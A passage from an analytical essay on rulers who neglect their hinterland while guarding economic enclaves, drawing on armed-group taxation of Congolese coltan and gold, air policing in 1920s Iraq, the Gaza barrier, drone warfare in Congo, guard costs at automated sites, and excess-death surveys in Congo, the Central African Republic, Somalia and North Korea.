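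The benefit of good national government may also shrink with distance from the capital. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2014), in *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa*, studied more than 200 ethnic groups whose homelands are split by a national border, so that people who share much of their culture and geography live under different governments. They used light visible from satellites at night as a measure of economic activity. On average, they found no more light on the side with better national institutions. Better institutions were associated with more light near capital cities, but the association weakened farther away.

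One interpretation is that many remote districts had little effective government to lose, whichever country they belonged to. If so, a ruler's withdrawal would do less harm there than in a town near the capital. But night lights are a poor guide to such harm, because they can miss economic activity in thinly settled farming country, and a vaccination campaign may save many children without producing any light. People and goods also cross these borders, which could even out incomes on the two sides.

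Neglect depends partly on the absence of a threat. Eibl and Hertog, who studied revolts and services, and Campante and colleagues, who studied distance and corruption, both found that rulers behave better when ordinary people can endanger them. But a threat prevents neglect only if the ruler can afford services and the rebels want something that services can provide. Otherwise the ruler may just send more soldiers. And a ruler who no longer faces a threat may keep up services that began in response to an earlier one, as in Oman.

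### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Armed groups took over much of eastern Congo in the late 1990s, so researchers can study how they behave where the state has withdrawn. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018) used the region to test Olson's idea that bandits who stay in one place start to protect and tax it. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. They worked with elders and other local experts, interviewed households privately, and reconstructed the history of each village and its mines for every year from 1995 to 2013. The data cover 411 mining sites, on average ten hours' walk from the village where the miners' families lived.

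Coltan is a bulky ore used in electronics. Porters carry it from the mine in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed man at a roadblock can see how much there is. A gold miner finds between one and ten grams a day and can swallow it to hide it. Sánchez de la Sierra reasoned that armed groups would tax coltan where it leaves the mine, but would have to tax gold indirectly, through the people who earn and spend the money.

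He used two price booms to compare them. In 2000 manufacturers rushed to buy coltan after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for safety. Congo produced too little gold to affect the world price, and the coltan spike came from speculation in the industry, so local fighting is unlikely to have caused either boom.

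When the world price of coltan doubled, a single armed group was about 5 percentage points more likely to control a coltan mine, about 4 points more likely to tax the ore on its way out, and 4 points more likely to provide security at the site. When the price of gold doubled, the main change came in the villages. Armed groups were about 8 points more likely to control them and 10 points more likely to provide security there. They also sold work permits at the mines, taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money.

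Coltan had the opposite effect on village government. Comparing the same armed groups over time, Sánchez de la Sierra found that a doubling of the price reduced their likelihood of running a tax office in the village by 5 to 6 percentage points, and of running a court by about as much. They could get what they wanted at the mine and put less effort into administering people. This is the closest statistical evidence for the enclave argument. An enclave's copper leaves through one port and its computing services through a few cables, so the ruler can likewise collect all the revenue there without knowing anything about the people outside.

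These estimates depend on villagers' memories of events up to about 20 years earlier. Different groups were also active during the two booms. Soldiers of the new national army, who ran their own protection rackets, were absent in 2000 but common when the gold price rose, which explains some of the contrast between the minerals. Coltan miners also dug by hand, so a group that taxed them had a reason to protect them that the owner of an automated mine would not have.

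### What armed rule did for villagers

Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare by combining their livestock purchases, the number of weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher in years when a local militia controlled the village, and 0.32 higher when an army unit did. Control by groups from outside the area, often with foreign ties, brought no gain. Since armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well, he also used a 2003 peace deal under which many of them withdrew. By this method, militia control raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations relative to villages that had no armed ruler in 2002, while control by outside groups had no clear effect.

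Nearly all of the 0.71 comes from people moving in. Savings in livestock hardly changed, and the rise in weddings is too uncertain to rely on. People may have moved to these villages for safety, without becoming any richer. The method also assumes that the peace deal affected villagers only by removing the armed groups, although the end of a war could change their lives in other ways.

Some of these groups ran quite elaborate governments. In 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and collected a monthly head tax from 38,480 adults in 108 villages, or about sixteen adults for each member. It also took a census and punished theft. If a ruler neglected the hinterland, some people there might get a government like this one, and whether they would be better off would depend largely on who ran it.

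A ruler who left such a government alone would let a rival raise money and recruits, but attacking its income could make life worse for the villagers. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a military operation stopped Congolese rebels from taxing villages, the rebels began to plunder them instead. *On the Ends of the State*, an earlier version of the work by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if they expect to keep collecting taxes for a long time. Drone strikes that kept every rival weak and on the move could therefore also lead to plunder, even if they never hit a villager.

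### Fighting over valuable sites

Armed groups may have to take a mine from someone else before they can settle there. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold municipalities. Over the whole period, Sánchez de la Sierra's estimates imply that doubling the price of coltan made an attack about 14 percentage points more likely. A higher gold price brought no clear increase. Attackers thus seem to have responded to whether they could tax a mineral as well as its value. They also needed a way to sell the coltan, since armed control of coltan mines rose mainly near airstrips.

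Berman, Couttenier, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine Is Mine!*, looked for the same connection across Africa by comparing half-degree squares with and without mines from 1997 to 2010, as the world prices of 14 minerals changed. Violence around mines increased when the price of their minerals rose. The estimates suggest that the commodity boom of those years might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries. Groups that captured a mining area also fought more elsewhere afterward, presumably because they could now afford to.

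World prices are a good basis for comparison because few African mines are large enough to affect them. The data on violence are a greater worry because they depend heavily on news reports, and journalists may pay more attention to a mining district during a boom. The averages also include mines that are guarded very differently, so they cannot show how often attackers would target a much better defended site.

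Valuable sites attract fighting, and an enclave ruler should expect more of it when prices are high. The worked example fixed the cost of attacks at 10 a year whatever the enclaves earned, but these results suggest that the cost would rise with their income. Higher income would also give the ruler more money for guards, and it is unclear whether that money or the cost of attacks would grow faster.

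The danger should vary with what a captor could do with the site. Rebels can sell coltan from an airstrip, but they could do little with copper without the railway and port, and an offshore oil platform would be even harder to exploit. A captured data centre would earn nothing if its customers cut the connection, so it is a poor prize for anyone who wants to run it, though not for someone who wants to destroy it or demand a ransom.

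## Remote and automated force in use today

Most of the guards described so far were people, and many of them deserted, stole or went unpaid. Machines already do part of their work. Governments have used aircraft to punish distant districts for a century, and cameras, remotely operated guns and drones now help guard borders, mines and power stations. None of these systems protects a ruler who has given up the rest of a country, but they give some idea of what it costs to guard a site or police a province with few people. In the worked example, whether the ruler policed the hinterland or left it depended on those costs.

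### British aircraft over Iraq

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. In 1920 a revolt spread along the Euphrates. Britain had about 60,000 British and Indian troops there, brought in more from India and spent some £40 million before it regained control. At least 6,000 Iraqis died. Some British newspapers were so angry about the cost that they called for Britain to leave. In March 1921 Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, adopted a cheaper plan, and in October 1922 the Royal Air Force took command of Iraq's defence.

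Before the air force took command in Iraq, the British army had punished a rebellious district by marching a column there, burning houses and crops, and marching back. The air force did much the same from above, with eight squadrons and a few companies of armoured cars. British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to less than £5 million a year by the later 1920s, and nearly all the British and Indian infantry had left by the end of the decade. Aircraft were only partly responsible for these reductions, because the revolt was over, many troops had left before the air force took command, and a new Iraqi government was raising its own army.

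Aircrews usually dropped a warning, then bombed a village's houses, herds and crops until it obeyed the government. Officers defended this as humane because people could leave before the bombs fell. But Arthur Harris, then a squadron commander in Iraq, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. Late in 1923 aircraft attacked poor farmers near Samawah, on the lower Euphrates, who had not paid their taxes, and killed 144 people.

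The pilots depended on people on the ground. Intelligence officers lived in the districts and told them which village belonged to which sheikh. The Iraq Levies, several thousand local men, many of them Assyrian Christians, served under British officers, held posts and followed up the bombing. The British flew their officials out of Sulaymaniyah, a town in the Kurdish north-east, in September 1922 and later bombed it repeatedly. But its ruler, Sheikh Mahmud Barzinji, lost it for good only when Iraqi troops entered in July 1924. He went on raiding until 1927, rebelled again in 1930 and surrendered in 1931.

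Cheap aircraft helped keep Britain in Iraq when the cost of soldiers might have forced it to leave. This is similar to the worked example, in which the ruler switched from neglecting land to policing it when holding it became cheaper. The precedent counts against the idea that remote force leads to neglect.

After Iraq became independent in 1932, Britain kept two air bases there, an arrangement closer to an enclave. In 1941 an Iraqi force of about 9,000 surrounded one of them, Habbaniya, west of Baghdad. The garrison had some 2,200 men, about half of them Levies, and its aircraft were mostly trainers, but it drove the besiegers off within a week. Air power worked well for defending a small, well-supplied site, though men on the ground still held the perimeter.

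### The barrier around Gaza

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and then controlled the territory mostly from outside, by blockade and air strikes. In December 2021 it finished a new barrier along the 65-kilometre land border for about $1.1 billion. The barrier had an underground concrete wall with sensors to block tunnels, and a six-metre steel fence above it with cameras, radar and remotely operated machine guns. It let the army keep fewer troops at the border, but soldiers in control rooms, most of them young women doing their military service, still had to watch the screens and operate the guns.

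At that price, about $17 million a kilometre, fencing the four circular sites in the imagined country would cost roughly $2 billion, and fencing both sides of the 600 kilometres of railway and power line another $20 billion. A ruler who did not fear tunnels could build a much cheaper fence, but the routes would still need about ten times as much of it as the sites.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups disabled many of the cameras and guns, broke through the fence in dozens of places and overran the headquarters of the division that guarded the border. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In February 2025 the Israeli military reported that more than 5,000 people had crossed in three waves, while 767 soldiers were on duty along the border. It concluded that it had failed in its mission to protect Israeli civilians. For years its commanders had believed that Hamas was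 deterred and could mount only a limited raid, and they had relied on the barrier and on early warning from intelligence.

The sensors and guns had coped with small groups, and the underground wall apparently worked, since the attackers crossed above ground. The fault may therefore lie with the commanders rather than the machines, but the two failures are hard to separate, because commanders who trust a barrier will move soldiers elsewhere, and they have more reason to trust it after it has worked through quiet years. An enclave ruler would be tempted to do the same after a few quiet decades.

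Gaza was a severe test because about two million people lived next to the fence, and an organised government there had years to prepare its attack. Israel controlled most of what went in and out and bombed the territory repeatedly, so this was not a case of neglect. Such an attack could come from a large abandoned city beside an enclave, but might never come from a thinly populated hinterland.

### Drones on both sides in Congo

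M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda supports with troops and weapons, captured the two main cities of eastern Congo, Goma and Bukavu, in early 2025. Many experts believe it could not have done so without drones, according to *Have Drones Given M23 a Regular Army's Reach in Eastern DR Congo?* (2026), an Institute for Security Studies analysis on allAfrica. The government had armed drones too, including the Chinese-made CH-4, but foreigners flew them. A private company, Congo Aviation, supplied the pilots until July 2025, when the government ended its contract after accusations that the company was to blame for the loss of the two cities. The government then hired the Algerian pilots directly, according to the UN Group of Experts' *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025).

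Even with aircraft, the Congolese government needed fighters on the ground. When it stepped up air strikes west of Goma in September and October 2025, it relied on local militias, the Wazalendo, whom it paid $300,000 a month and supplied with weapons and food by helicopter. It also relied on the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu armed group that it had promised to "neutralize" under a peace agreement. After the army publicly ordered the FDLR to surrender in October, some officers privately assured the group that they would keep working with it, the UN Group of Experts found. Britain's Levies also served as ground fighters alongside aircraft in Iraq, but under much closer control.

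Congo's government has also borrowed drone crews for single battles. Erik Prince, founder of the American security company Blackwater, had a contract to help it collect more mining revenue. After M23 seized the city of Uvira in December 2025, Prince's men went there to operate drones and help the army secure it, then returned to their revenue work, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Herald, *Trump ally Prince sent men, drones to help Congo's army*. Prince's men supported Congolese special forces on the ground, and Israeli advisers were training two special forces battalions, according to The New Arab's *Israeli trainers and 'Blackwater' played a key role in Congo army's capture*. The drones' contribution is hard to judge because M23 had pulled out after the United States threatened to retaliate.

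Behalal (2026) argues in *Violence for sale* that hired force of this kind drives the conflict because the companies and militias profit from the disorder they are supposed to end. If a ruler replaced soldiers with contractors and their drones, the contractors might therefore prefer a war to a quiet enclave.

Several reports say M23 has used the Turkish-made YIHA-III, a drone that flies into its target and explodes. The group also converts commercial drones. Rwanda's army jams and falsifies navigation signals, which makes the Congolese government's equipment less reliable. John Ngono, of the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, told the Institute for Security Studies that M23 now does most of the technical work itself and depends less on Rwandan trainers. He also said more drones had flown in the past year than in all the years since the army began using them in 2022.

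### The plan for 20,000 mining guards

In April 2026, while both sides were buying drones, Congo's mines inspectorate created a paramilitary force of human guards for the mines, with a $100 million budget, under partnerships with the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The force is to protect mines and investments, escort minerals to processing plants and border posts, and take over security work that soldiers do now, according to Reuters' *Congo launches $100m US-backed mining guard to secure sites* (2026). The inspectorate wants more than 20,000 guards by the end of 2028. Semafor's *DR Congo plans $100m to create mine security force* reports that insecurity is a major worry for mining companies considering Congo.

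The timetable soon slipped. Recruitment was to begin in May 2026, and the first 2,500 to 3,000 guards were to start work that December after six months of training, according to Financial Afrik's *Un projet de garde minière doté de 100 millions USD* (2026) and Reuters. At the end of June the government was still preparing the decree to authorise the force and negotiating with a private company to train it. It now planned to start training in September and have the first battalion in the Katanga copper region by January 2027, according to Miningmx's *DRC plans 20,000-strong private mining guard force* (2026). That leaves about four months for training instead of six.

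The people already guarding the mines show why a government might want to replace them. In Lualaba, a province of the old Katanga region, the mines police share the work with private security firms, and teams linked to Prince have been working at mines near Kolwezi and Kisangani, according to allAfrica's *Une unité spéciale pour sécuriser les mines* (2026). Soldiers are also at the mines, often illegally. The campaign group AFREWATCH (2025) says that Republican Guard soldiers opened fire on artisanal miners, who dig by hand, at the Mulondo quarry in November 2025. Some miners drowned in flooded trenches as they fled.

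A president who cannot get soldiers to obey an order to withdraw has an obvious reason to prefer machines. allAfrica's *Félix Tshisekedi ordonne le retrait immédiat des militaires et policiers déployés illégalement* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 the Congolese president ordered soldiers and police to leave sites where they had been deployed illegally. The regional commander soon announced a withdrawal from one site near Kolwezi, but local people said that no soldier had left, according to allAfrica's *La société civile pointe la présence persistante de militaires* (2026). Oeil d'Afrique's *Militaires sur les sites miniers* (2026) reports that at the end of October the Congolese organisation Justicia still counted about 5,000 soldiers, not including police, at mines in Lualaba and Haut-Katanga.

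Hiring outsiders has also caused problems. On 10 November 2026 the authorities arrested around thirty foreign employees of the mining company Minexx. Africa Intelligence's *Detained former soldiers linked to failed mine-security contract* (2026) links the case to mine security. Later that month Tshisekedi was reinforcing the mining police and giving the head of the mines inspectorate a national coordinator to help run it, according to Africa Intelligence's *Tshisekedi reinforces mining police to combat looting* (2026).

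Congo's plan to train 20,000 mine guards is good evidence that, in 2026, a state already fighting a drone war did not expect machines to do this job within three years. It is weaker evidence about what machines could do. The budget comes to about $5,000 per guard, so a machine would have to be very cheap to replace one. Many of the guards will also do work that has little to do with keeping people out, such as helping to bring artisanal miners into the legal trade and tracing minerals to the border. Artisanal miners often dig illegally on company land, so the guards have to deal with people who are already inside the site.

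### Sites that run with few people

Some valuable sites already operate with nobody there. Equinor's Oseberg H oil platform in the North Sea, which began producing in 2018, is controlled from another platform. It has no living quarters and needs only one or two maintenance visits a year. But Oseberg H is safe because it stands at sea and few people have any reason to attack it, so although it shows how far automation can cut the number of workers, it doesn't show whether automation can cut the number of guards.

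American nuclear power stations are a better guide to guarding, because regulators require them to be ready for an armed assault. In the 2010s the industry employed roughly 9,000 security officers at about sixty sites, around 150 per site, even though the sites had fences, cameras and intrusion sensors. Regulators require at least ten armed responders on duty at all times. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so ten posts need about fifty. Most of the other officers search vehicles, check passes and watch screens, and machines could take over more of that work.

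The US National Nuclear Security Administration began using patrol robots at its Nevada test site in 2010. Each robot drives a set route. When it detects something, an operator looks through its camera and decides whether to send guards. The robots replace human patrols but not the guards who confront intruders.

At 150 officers each, the four sites in the imagined country would need only 600 guards. So a compact site that nobody else uses doesn't need a large force even now, and an enclave ruler might worry less about the number of guards than about their loyalty. The railway and power line would be harder to guard with so few people. In Mali, drones watch over the fuel convoys, but soldiers still have to ride with them.

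### Drones against fixed sites

An army can use drones to attack a mine as well as to protect one. In May 2025, M23 rebels took the Twangiza gold mine, the only industrial-scale gold mine in the two Kivu provinces of eastern Congo, and began repairing its roads. The UN Group of Experts reported that the Congolese army bombed the mine twice in October, damaging its power supply and destroying two fuel tanks and part of the processing plant. The experts do not specify whether the army used drones or crewed aircraft. The army has also used drones against Rubaya, according to army sources cited by the Institute for Security Studies on allAfrica. Rubaya produces around 15 per cent of the world's coltan and earns M23 an estimated $800,000 a month. Air strikes could reduce M23's income from these mines without returning either one to government control.

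The rebels can do this as well. In February 2026 M23 attacked Kisangani airport, about 400 kilometres from the front line, with explosive drones and significantly damaged the control tower and runway. The airport was the army's drone base and a supply centre for its troops in the Kivus. The attack showed that an armed group with a foreign backer could reach a site deep in government territory without taking the land in between.

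Data centres are vulnerable too. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fire-fighting systems, and advised customers to move their work elsewhere. The imagined ruler's computing customers could switch to another country in a few days and might leave after a single strike. Copper buyers would probably be more patient, because a damaged mine still has its ore. But Iran is a large state with its own drone industry, and few groups living on neglected land could match it without help.

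### How much the machines do alone

A 2023 directive of the US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some ships have carried such guns for decades, because a missile may arrive before a sailor can react. Newer drones mix human and machine control. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its drones had software that could recognise the aircraft and their weak points. The drones flew themselves at first, then human pilots took over, according to The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*.

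Recognising a bomber on a runway is much easier than telling a rebel from a farmer in a market, so automated weapons suit an enclave better than a province. A ruler who bans everyone from a strip along the railway, and does not care if a lost herder is killed, can set the machines to fire at anyone who enters. Policing a town requires telling attackers from bystanders. In the worked example, this difference favours neglect. Better software would reduce it and make policing more attractive.

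Drones that fly themselves also need a crew on the ground. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who studied the video. Five such patrols, one over each site and one along the line, would need 840 people, more than the 600 guards in the earlier estimate. Software can now do much of the watching and some of the flying, so a modern force might need far fewer people, though mechanics are harder to replace. Accounts from late 2026 of the war in Congo still described hired pilots, outside technicians and trainers on the government side, and UN experts said the army used its Turkish drones with "external technical or operational assistance".

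### When rivals can buy the same machines

Machines are already good at watching a fence and striking a known target, but people still repair them, bring in fuel and parts, and occupy the ground afterwards, as the Levies did in Iraq and the Wazalendo do in Congo. An enclave ruler needs fewer of these people than a conqueror does, because the ruler wants to hold less ground. This advantage shrinks if people outside the enclaves have machines too.

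The New Atlantis essay argues that cheap drones with AI will let small groups attack infrastructure far from where they live, and that states will lose control of parts of the world to warlords or companies. But its main examples are attacks by two states, Israel and Ukraine, whose intelligence services spent a long time preparing them. The rebel group M23 is better evidence for the claim, although it had Rwanda's help. A group without a foreign backer could still convert commercial drones, but would find it much harder to hit a target 400 kilometres away.

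To keep every drone launcher at least 400 kilometres from a single site, the ruler would have to control a circle of about 500,000 square kilometres, the area of the whole imagined country. A buffer like Lyautey's mountain crest would not stop long-range drones, so the ruler would have to shoot them down, put the most valuable equipment underground, or find the workshops and launch crews before an attack. Finding them would require sensors or informers throughout the hinterland, which is a step towards policing it.

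The worked example puts a rough limit on how much damage the ruler could accept. Once the land was cheap to hold, policing it lost 4 a year, so the ruler would do better to police it if drones raised the cost of attacks above 4. But rivals' drones would also make patrols more dangerous. If that raised the cost of holding the land from 5 to 10, policing would lose 9 a year, and the ruler would tolerate attacks costing up to that much before sending anyone into the hinterland. The spread of drones could therefore end neglect or prolong it, depending on whether drones do more harm to the enclaves or to the forces sent out from them.

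## Surveys of deaths and living conditions where the state has withdrawn

The worked example counts only the ruler's gains and losses. For the people outside the enclaves, the most important effect is how many more of them would die. Researchers have tried to measure these excess deaths in countries whose governments stopped serving much of the population, usually by going door to door and asking who has died.

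Where the state has withdrawn, people may die because they have lost services like vaccination and clean water, because armed men kill or rob them, or because someone has cut them off from their fields, trade or aid. Surveys rarely separate these causes. A child may die of malaria because the clinic closed, because soldiers took the family's money, or because a roadblock kept the medicine out. Only the loss of services follows directly from neglect in the strict sense, although neglect may make the other harms more likely.

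### How researchers estimate excess deaths

Interviewers choose villages at random, then choose households within them. They list everyone who lives in each household and ask about births and deaths since some memorable date. This gives a death rate, from which researchers subtract the rate they would expect in normal conditions:

excess deaths = (measured rate − normal rate) × population × time

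Suppose a survey finds 2.0 deaths per 1,000 people a month where 1.5 would be normal. In a country of 50 million, the extra 0.5 per 1,000 comes to 300,000 deaths a year. Among the 15 million people in the imagined hinterland, the same excess rate would mean 90,000 deaths a year. A village of 500 would have only three more deaths a year than usual, which its inhabitants might put down to bad luck.

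Nobody can observe the normal death rate, because it is the rate that would have occurred otherwise. If the researchers had assumed a normal rate of 2.0 instead of 1.5, they would have found no excess deaths. Countries with failing governments often kept poor records even in better times. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* lists migration and missing records for normal years as common problems in estimating famine deaths.

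### Congo's disputed millions

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, carried out five surveys of deaths in Congo between 2000 and 2007. Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues describe the last one, which was based on interviews with 14,000 households in 35 health districts across all eleven provinces, in *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*. They found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month between January 2006 and April 2007, against an average of 1.4 for sub-Saharan Africa. They estimated 727,000 excess deaths in those sixteen months (range 522,000 to 1.05 million). Together with the earlier surveys, this brought the estimated total of excess deaths since August 1998 to 5.4 million, including 2.1 million after the war formally ended in 2002.

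Violence caused only 0.4 per cent of the deaths in the last survey. Malaria, diarrhoea and chest infections were among the main causes, and children under five made up 19 per cent of the population but 47 per cent of the deaths. Peace alone was evidently not enough to lower the death rate, which rose from 1.5 to 2.1 between the surveys of 2003–04 and 2006–07 in former rebel territory where the fighting had stopped. Floods and poor harvests may explain the rise, or the later survey may have sampled unhealthier districts by chance. The rate fell slightly in the five violent eastern provinces, which received most of the peacekeepers and aid.

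A research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada challenged the total in its *Human Security Report*. Its director, Andrew Mack, told Voice of America (2010) that the IRC had not carried out the first two surveys scientifically, and that the last one was much better but assumed too low a normal death rate. The group also compared child deaths in the first two surveys with those in a separate national health survey and concluded that the early tolls were far too high, according to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010). The objection affects much of the total, because the IRC placed 3.3 million of the 5.4 million deaths in the east during the war, and the first two surveys covered most of those years. African Arguments' *Are Wars Becoming Less Lethal?* (2010) reports the group's view that the total was three times too high. That would leave about 1.8 million deaths, still more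 than in any other African conflict of the decade.

The IRC took 1.5 deaths per 1,000 a month as normal for most of its estimates. The Canadian group preferred 2.0, the rate in western Congo in 2000, according to Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010). In a country of 50 million, this difference changes the estimate by 300,000 excess deaths a year. For the last survey, a simple national calculation gives about 770,000 excess deaths with a normal rate of 1.4, and about 190,000 with 2.0. Congo Research Group leaned towards the IRC, whose rate was already higher than the available Congolese figures of 1.3 for 1984 and 1.2 for 1996.

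The right normal rate also depends on the question. Estimating how many people the war killed requires subtracting the death rate Congo would have had without the war, which may have been high after decades of Mobutu's rule. But the state had largely stopped serving western Congo by 2000, so using that region's death rate as normal removes the harm done by neglect from the estimate. For judging neglect, the average for other African countries is the better standard, even if it makes the war look deadlier than it was.

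Other errors can make the estimated death rate too low. Interviewers found more than a fifth of the selected households empty and replaced them with neighbours. When the IRC traced some of the empty households in its 2002 survey, their death rate was 43 per cent higher than that of households where someone had been home.

### Inside and outside government control

In the Central African Republic, rebels have held much of the country for about two decades. Gang, O'Keeffe and Roberts (2023), in *Cross-sectional survey in Central African Republic finds mortality 4-times higher than UN*, compared areas the government mostly controlled in 2022 with areas it mostly did not. They picked buildings at random from satellite images and sent interviewers, often by motorcycle, to the ten households nearest each one. The teams reached 70 of the 80 chosen places and interviewed 699 households with 5,070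 members. An earlier survey, *Mortality beyond emergency threshold in a silent crisis*, covered only the prefecture of Ouaka in 2020.

The table converts their daily rates to monthly ones, so that they match the figures for Congo.

| Place and period | Households | Deaths per 1,000 a month | Share of deaths from violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 2006–07 | 14,000 | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| Central African Republic, mostly inside government control, 2022 | 369 | 4.0 | 6% |
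| Central African Republic, mostly outside government control, 2022 | 330 | 5.6 | 7% |
| Ouaka prefecture, 2020 | 591 | 4.0 | 13% |

Fighting, as well as the absence of government, may have contributed to the gap of 1.6 in death rates between the two halves of the country. Village leaders reported fighting nearby in two-thirds of the places surveyed outside government control and in none inside it. Most of those who reported fighting said that "Russian" groups were involved, probably meaning mercenaries from the Wagner company. Direct killing accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, though fighting also keeps people from their fields. About half of those who died had sought medical care, with no clear difference between the two zones, so a lack of clinics may not explain much of the gap either. Hunger may explain more. Across both zones, adults were eating 1.2 meals a day, down from 2.7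 before the crisis.

The death rate in areas under government control was also very high. Child survival in Equatorial Guinea suggests that a government can hold a district and still do little to keep its people alive.

The United Nations estimated the national death rate at about 1.0 per 1,000 people a month, less than a quarter of what the survey found. Gang and colleagues argue that the UN's model relied on poor data, including a 2010 survey limited to government-held villages accessible by vehicle. Many other surveys have found rates two to six times the UN's, according to *Learning from health information challenges in the Central African Republic*.

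The UN figure is probably too low, but the 2022 survey also has odd results. It found 57 deaths and 43 births per 1,000 people a year, so the population would have been shrinking by about 1.5 per cent a year even if nobody had emigrated. That is possible in a terrible year but harder to believe in normal years, and a national survey in 2009 found an even higher death rate. Young children also accounted for only 18 per cent of the deaths, compared with 47 per cent in Congo. Families may have left out babies who died, or counted adult relatives who had lived elsewhere.

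### Somalia without a government

Somalia provides the strongest evidence against the assumption that losing a government is harmful. Its dictator, Siad Barre, fell in 1991, and for the next fifteen years nobody managed to restore a central government. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) compared 18 measures of living conditions in 1985–90, Barre's last years, with the same measures in 2000–05, and found that 14 had improved. Infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, and the share of people with access to a health facility rose from 28 to 55 per cent. Adult literacy and school enrolment got worse, access to water did not change, and the income figures were too unreliable to compare.

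At the end of the 1980s, Barre's government spent less than 1 per cent of national income on economic and social services. It also seized land, printed money until savings were worthless and killed its opponents. When it collapsed, Somalis lost few services and escaped its abuses. Official cattle exports to Kenya more than doubled between 1991 and 2000.

The comparison leaves out 1991 and 1992, when civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people. If Somalia had eight million people and 45 births per 1,000 a year, the fall in infant deaths saved about 13,000 babies a year. At that rate, it would take more than twenty years to save as many people as the war and drought killed. Withdrawing from a district would not necessarily start a civil war there, but armed groups may fight over what is left.

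Leeson also found that Somalia had improved faster than its neighbours on most of the available measures. But Ethiopia, which had a government throughout, reduced infant deaths by 29 per cent, against Somalia's 24. Leeson acknowledges that remittances from Somalis abroad and foreign relief may also have helped Somalia. The northern regions of Somaliland and Puntland also had governments of a sort. Some of the data are hard to believe. The reported share of babies with low birth weight fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, far below the rate in rich countries.

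Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh's *Somalia after state collapse* compared Somalia with a broader set of African countries and also found that its relative performance had improved. The economist Dani Rodrik was more sceptical, and debated with Leeson whether order without a state can extend beyond small groups. In Cato Unbound's *Scaling Up, International Trade, and Demand for Government* (2007), Rodrik summarises Leeson as replying that honest traders can find ways to show that they are honest, that countries trade with one another without a world government, and that rich countries have big governments because they can afford them. Leeson made a narrower claim about Somalia itself in Cato Unbound's *Anarchy Q & A* (2007), arguing that trying to turn it into Botswana, one of Africa's better-governed countries, would only produce another Barre.

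Somalia supports the idea that some people would be better off neglected than policed, but it is poor evidence about people who lose a government that had been running their schools and water systems.

### Who fills the gap

Somalis settled many disputes through customary law and sent money through private dealers. Political scientists including Thomas Risse and Tanja Börzel have studied many such arrangements in "areas of limited statehood", where a government cannot enforce its decisions or control the use of force. They find that elders, companies, aid agencies and armed groups often provide some order and services there. The strength of the state is only loosely related to how well people are served, so people in two equally ungoverned districts may fare very differently.

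It is harder to show that a particular provider saved lives. In December 2000 the IRC began supplying clinics, improving water and vaccinating children in Katana, a mostly rural district of eastern Congo with about 345,000 people. *Assessing the impact of humanitarian assistance in the health sector* reports that monthly deaths there fell from 4.9 per 1,000 people to 2.8 and then 1.9 within two years, while clinic visits more than doubled. The IRC credited its programme, but its own surveys also found falls of about 60 per cent in two other eastern districts, from 7.5 to 3.0 in Kalima and from 10.8 to 4.2 in Kalemie. Unless those districts received similar help, much of Katana's improvement probably had other causes, such as a lull in the war.

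In many rural areas of Mali, the main alternative to the state is JNIM, the jihadist group that has also blockaded Bamako. Its judges settle disputes over land, cattle and theft, often faster and more cheaply than state courts did. In return, it collects zakat, the Islamic levy on crops and herds, forbids people to help the army, and dictates how women dress. It has closed state schools, though it allows Koranic ones in some places. These terms differ from village to village, partly because the conflict also involves rebels and self-defence militias (Tangara, 2026, *Governing Under JNIM in Mali*).

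Villages that refuse armed groups' demands may be besieged. In October 2020 fighters surrounded Farabougou, in central Mali, and kept its farmers from their fields at harvest time until negotiators arranged a truce the following spring. Even a village that might cope without the state, because it had never had a clinic, could not last long without its harvest. Few surveyors can work in such places, so nobody knows how many people these sieges have killed.

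If an enclave ruler left people to a group like this one, they would have a court and a tax collector but few teachers or nurses. Aid agencies could reach them only with the group's permission.

### The famine in North Korea

Unlike these governments, North Korea's may have deliberately stopped feeding part of its population to protect the rest. In the early 1990s about 70 per cent of North Koreans depended on state rations. The Soviet Union and China then cut their subsidies, harvests shrank, and a famine followed from about 1994 to about 1998.

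*The Politics of Famine in North Korea* (Natsios 1999) argued that the government stopped sending food to four eastern provinces in 1994 because they mattered less to its survival than the west did. Natsios, a former American aid official, had interviewed refugees on the Chinese border. Natsios says in the Wilson Center's *How did the North Korean famine happen* that the region received no food deliveries for two and a half years, while the government kept the capital, Pyongyang, supplied. The north-east was full of factories and mines that had lost their fuel and materials, so it resembled a hinterland whose people no longer produced much that the ruler wanted.

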